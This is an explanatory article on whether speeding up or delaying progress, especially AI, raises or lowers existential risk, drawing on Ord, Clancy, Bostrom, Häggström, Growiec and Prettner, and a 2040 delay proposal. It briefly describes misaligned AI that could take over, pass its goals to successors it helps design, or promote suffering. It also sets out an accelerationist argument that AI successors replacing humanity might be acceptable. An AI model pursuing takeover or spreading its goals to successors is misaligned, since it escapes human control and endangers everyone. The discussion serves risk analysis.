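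The effect of faster progress on transition risk depends on whether dangerous developments are worse when they come close together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the pace of progress raised to some power ζ. Doubling the pace multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time the same advances take, so cumulative risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, each new technology carries the same risk at any pace, so going faster doesn't change cumulative risk. Doubling the pace raises cumulative risk by 41% if ζ is 1.5 and lowers it by 29% if ζ is 0.5.

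Faster growth is more likely to reduce transition risk under optimal policy, partly because, in the model, one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can do this, but protective equipment cannot, since every laboratory needs its own.

In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises existential risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post about the paper, if ζ is above 1, there can be a pace beyond which the extra transition risk outweighs the reduction in state risk. Whether an advancement is safe then depends on whether progress is slower or faster than that pace, and determining this requires evidence about the actual risks as well as the model.

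### What a year of science is worth

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses forecasts of one such risk, engineered pandemics. Before accounting for this risk, Clancy estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. But science may soon allow small groups to design deadly viruses. Clancy assumes that this danger begins around 2038, and that pausing science for a year would delay both its start and the benefits of new discoveries.

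A simplified version of the calculation covers a child born when the danger begins and that child's own child. A year of science exposes both to an extra chance of dying, d. It also improves the younger one's lifetime wellbeing by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The harms and benefits balance when 2d equals the sum of these gains, so d is about 0.2%. In Clancy's preferred full model, the break-even point is 0.12% a year.

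To estimate the danger, Clancy used a forecasting tournament in which biosecurity experts debated superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting near-term events.

| Added annual risk from engineered pandemics | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person dies | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Chance of human extinction | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

For comparison, Covid-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021. Both estimates of individual mortality are well below the break-even point, so science remains worthwhile if extinction is impossible. When the model includes the possibility of extinction, the experts' figures imply, in one version, that faster science is harmful if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters,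 and only 14 biosecurity experts took part.

A longtermist values the future far more highly. If humanity has the invented world's 9 million units ahead of it once the danger is over, an extra year of exposure means an expected loss of about 18 units on the superforecasters' figure and about 2,050 on the experts'. Both losses exceed the 9 units gained by advancing progress one year when humanity's end is exogenous.

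This calculation assumes that science brings forward the start of the danger but not its end. In Clancy's main model, the danger lasts until some major change in civilisation, and science does not affect when that change comes. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, progress also ends the danger. If a year of science brought both the start and the end forward by a year, humanity would spend no extra time in danger. If the danger has already begun and science can only hasten its end, faster science reduces the risk. Clancy considers this possibility too, and both groups' forecasts imply that the annual risk of engineered pandemics will fall after 2050.

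### Stagnation, factory farming and uneven progress

Some defenders of progress argue that societies cannot stand still, and that those that stop advancing will decline and become more vulnerable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk partly supports this argument, since staying forever at a level of technology that carries any danger makes catastrophe certain. Going backwards would not help for long, because although the world of 1924 may have been safer than today's, people returned to it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

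Ord accepts that progress may be better than stasis, and that we should protect it if it is fragile. But these are reasons not to stop progress, and he is asking whether to speed it up. If the world is most stable when the economy grows by 3–5% a year, raising growth may be good at 2% but bad at 5%.

An advancement can also be good because the present is bad. Someone might think that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs all the value in human lives, and that progress will eventually end that suffering. Then v0 is negative, and skipping a year at today's level is a benefit even if humanity's end comes a year sooner. Ord replied that this could well be correct but is very different from the usual case for progress, whose supporters seldom think that civilisation does more harm than good. The argument also works only if progress is what ends factory farming. If factory farming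 would end on a fixed date anyway, greater prosperity might mean more of it before then.

The most practical objection is that nobody can advance everything evenly, since real projects advance particular things such as vaccines, computer chips or court systems. Ord agrees that advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, which he calls differential progress, could greatly change how long humanity lasts and how well it lives. But this justifies advancing only some kinds of progress. If advancing everything would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, advancing the remaining parts is probably even worse than advancing everything. Ord suggests this could be a reason to favour moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay technological, economic and scientific progress.

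Differential progress requires people to tell safe research from dangerous research in advance. In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that they could, writing that helpful and dangerous techniques are too entangled for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought secrecy could keep them apart for perhaps half a decade. Clancy answers that a few years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close.

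## What the model implies for accelerating or delaying AI

Ord's chapter barely discusses AI. A reader of the 2023 draft pointed out that AI may be the only realistic way to advance progress by much, because sufficiently advanced AI could bring every later milestone so much closer that other efforts to speed up progress would hardly matter. Ord agreed that he should have covered this. He thought advancing AI might roughly advance everything, which would make an advancement easier to achieve through AI and harder in any other way. Even so, he thought it was easier to reduce existential risk by 0.0001% than to advance AI by a year, especially if advancing AI must not add enough risk to cancel the benefit. In the invented world, 0.0001% is also the break-even point for a one-year advancement.

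Ord has since argued for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, whereas a moratorium stays in place until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. He does not yet know whether it should limit what AI systems can do, how much they improve each year, or the computing power used for AI that does AI research. Even a 1% chance of extinction, he says, amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, before counting future generations. He also accepts that a moratorium could provoke a backlash, or leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race when it ends.

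### Automated research as an advancement

Ord has not applied his formulas to AI research, but they fit it well. *Broad Timelines* defines transformative AI as AI that would be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and would double the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median estimate for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

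A permanent doubling would be a speed-up with γ = 2, worth +500,000 in the invented world if humanity's end is exogenous and −4.5 million if it is endogenous. But if a company starts the doubling a year earlier than someone else would have, it causes only a small part of this effect. During that year, humanity makes two years' worth of progress instead of one. Progress then runs at the doubled pace either way, so the extra year's worth of progress puts humanity only six months ahead. This half-year advancement is worth about +4.5 if the end is exogenous and −0.5 if it is endogenous. However fast automated research is, starting it a year early can't put humanity more than a year ahead.

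Ord thinks that AI systems improving AI will probably not set off an intelligence explosion, and that progress may flatten out after a temporary acceleration. If a burst produced five years of progress in one year, and would never have happened otherwise, it would advance progress by four years. With an exogenous end, that is worth 36 units, as much as improving survival by four parts in a million.

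Such a burst could easily add more risk than that. Ord worries that AI will speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and that a misaligned model could pass its goals on to the successors it helps design. People learned to manage cars and guns by living with weaker versions first, but a sudden jump in AI could skip the manageable accidents that would otherwise warn society and lead to regulation.

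### The case for acceleration

Some supporters of faster AI development reject this way of deciding. They want AI soon because it could bring better medicine and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today, and they think these are the only effects anyone can predict. Even experts on housing policy, for example, disagree about what a rule will do over the next twenty or thirty years. These supporters see no reason to treat AI differently from a devastating war, which almost nobody would support because someone had calculated that it would do more good than harm over the next billion years.

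These supporters also argue that AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build a civilisation and settle the galaxies themselves, whereas an asteroid might leave nobody to do so. On their view, Bostrom's 2003 argument works for an asteroid, but extinction caused by AI would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive and not an astronomical one. If longtermists reply that AI systems would have no conscious experiences and so no moral value, the supporters answer that nobody has shown why only biological brains could be conscious. They add that a delay might only postpone an inevitable transition to a world run by AI.

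They also do not expect a delay to make AI much safer. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. One critic suggested accelerating medical AI and holding back general-purpose systems, which would be a form of differential progress. The reply was that medical AI alone would not cure ageing or cancer, because new treatments also depend on many other industries. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which need large plants for liquefying helium. General-purpose AI could build up all those industries at once, and this usefulness also makes it dangerous.

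The difficulty of predicting the distant future is a good argument against plans to steer it in detail. It is a weaker argument against trying to prevent extinction, because we know without a forecast that extinction is permanent. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on how good an AI civilisation would be and on whether a delay would reduce the risk of extinction.

### A ten-year delay for one percentage point

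One advocate of acceleration would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people might die while waiting for cures. Ord's formulas favour the delay in both cases. In the invented world with an exogenous end, a ten-year delay loses about 90 units of value. The future there is worth 9 million units, so lowering the risk by one percentage point gains 90,000, before conditioning on survival.

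| Effect of the ten-year delay | Value in the invented world |
|---|---|
| Risk falls by one point, and extinction leaves nothing of value | about +89,900 |
| Risk falls by one point, but AI successors would supply half the lost value | about +44,900 |
| Risk falls by one point, but AI successors would supply 99.9% of it | about 0 |
| Risk stays the same, exogenous end | −90 |
| Risk stays the same, endogenous end | +10 |
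| Risk rises by one point, and extinction leaves nothing of value | about −90,100 |

AI successors would have to supply about 99.9% of the lost value to reverse the conclusion. Ord counts worthy successors as part of humanity, so he could agree that an excellent AI civilisation would preserve most of the future's value. But even someone who sees a 99% chance that the successors would be as good as humanity, and a 1% chance that they would be worthless, should still value the percentage point of safety at 900 units, ten times the value lost to the delay. MacAskill noted in the 2023 discussion that a misaligned AI might also promote suffering, which would make the outcome worse than an empty universe.

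The claim that delay doesn't reduce risk is a more serious challenge. A ten-year delay needs to lower extinction risk by only 0.001 percentage points to break even, but an equally small increase in risk would make it harmful. We can't tell from the model which is more likely, and the history of aeroplanes is limited evidence, since no air crash could have killed everyone.

### Counting only people alive today

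The conclusion also changes under a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adopts this view to work out when to launch superintelligence. The calculation then depends on how long people now alive can expect to live, rather than on the length of humanity's future. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

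His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they could expect some 1,400 more years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends on the very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

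The ten-year delay looks much worse by this standard. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during those ten years, while reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would save 80 million in expectation. The delay would still be worthwhile if superintelligence could prevent only a tenth of those deaths, but not if it could prevent most of them.

Never launching is not the only alternative, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Let p₀ be the risk of a launch today, r the rate at which that risk declines, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best waiting time is

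t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. Using his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these waits:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
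| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Delaying AI achieves little if safety research is very slow, and only a short delay is needed if it is very fast. A long delay makes sense only if the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow rate.

These waits are probably too short. The formula's death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, matches an average of 40 years of life remaining, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population each year. Most people alive today are not yet old, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than the formula assumes. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, a death rate of 0.8% raises the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. The true figure is somewhat lower, since death rates will rise as today's population ages.

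Death rates matter less in Bostrom's more detailed models, which discount future years and let the pace of safety research vary. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches human abilities across the board, because researchers can then test the real system. He expects the easiest improvements to be gone after a year or so. He therefore often recommends pausing for months or a few years once AGI is built, and in some scenarios hurrying to reach it. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain and less to lose from a launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier one.

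Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work, along with "arcane" matters such as the moral status of digital minds. In reply to critics online, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible view.

He also lists ways a real pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later attempts, push research into secret military projects, or let computing power accumulate, so that progress is explosive when it resumes. It might also become a permanent ban, which is the most serious danger on a longtermist view. If a moratorium had little more than a 1% chance of freezing humanity at today's level for the invented world's million years, the expected loss would cancel the gain from one percentage point of safety.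 That assumption is extreme, since other kinds of progress would presumably continue, but the calculation is a reason to care how a moratorium could end.

### Preferences and consent

Bostrom's paper dismayed the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accepts that Bostrom states his assumptions openly, but thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this half of the analysis first, because policymakers might act on it before Bostrom gets to the other half.

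Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what people alive today want, because it measures the length and quality of their own lives, while many of them also care about future generations. Bostrom does consider concern for others, and argues that it roughly cancels out because the young care about the old and the old care about the young. That reply covers only concern for people who already exist, and nothing similar offsets a wish for humanity to continue. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

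Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon asks the patient before a risky operation, but a company launching superintelligence would be risking everyone's life. Häggström thinks that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Ord similarly says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity thought it desirable. Ord's formulas measure only value, so they don't account for consent. Even with majority support, a launch would expose some people to a risk they had rejected, and a moratorium would also override the wishes of a dying patient who would gladly take the gamble.

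### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Economists have reached a far lower limit on acceptable extinction risk than Bostrom's 97%. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between a safe world whose economy grows at 1.75% a year and one in which AI takes over and either kills everyone at once or raises growth to 30%. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year. The highest risk of extinction worth accepting depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

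| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The limit drops so sharply because wellbeing has a ceiling when θ is above 1. No amount of wealth can raise people's wellbeing past that ceiling, whereas extinction takes away everything they already have.

The baseline figure also depends on how close people's wellbeing already is to its maximum. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the level at which life has zero value. With θ at 1.5, this puts present wellbeing at 99.5% of the maximum, so growth can add almost nothing. If consumption were only 100 times that level, the acceptable risk would be about 6%. That would still be far below 97%, mainly because this planner gains only consumption, while Bostrom's calculation adds more than a thousand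 years to each life. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the gamble would look better if AI also reduced deaths from other causes.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner in the baseline would accept AI that was certain to cause human extinction, as long as this happened at least 196 years after the takeover, because everything after that date makes up less than 0.3% of the total. This is an odd result for a longtermist. Ord does not discount future wellbeing, so in the invented world he would count the same extinction as the loss of nearly the whole million years.

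Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe if nobody could stop its development. Even with θ at 1, where wellbeing has no ceiling, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. This conclusion is more robust than the 0.28% limit because it does not require θ to be above 1.

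### A proposal to wait until 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan calls for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown. Under the plan, companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and publish almost everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, says a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises.

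The length of this delay depends on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030. If superintelligence followed quickly, waiting until 2040 would mean a delay of about ten years. In the invented world, that delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. Someone who counts only people alive today, and expects superintelligence to prevent all deaths from the day it arrives, would require a reduction of nearly 8 points. If Ord's median of 2038 is more accurate, the delay is about two years and both required reductions are a fifth as large.

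The AI Futures Project's plan would spread development over perhaps a decade, while Bostrom would move quickly to AGI and pause there. Pausing that late would let researchers study the system they are worried about. But Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it could not pause alone for long. A longer pause would need an agreement between companies or governments, which they would probably have to negotiate before AGI arrived.
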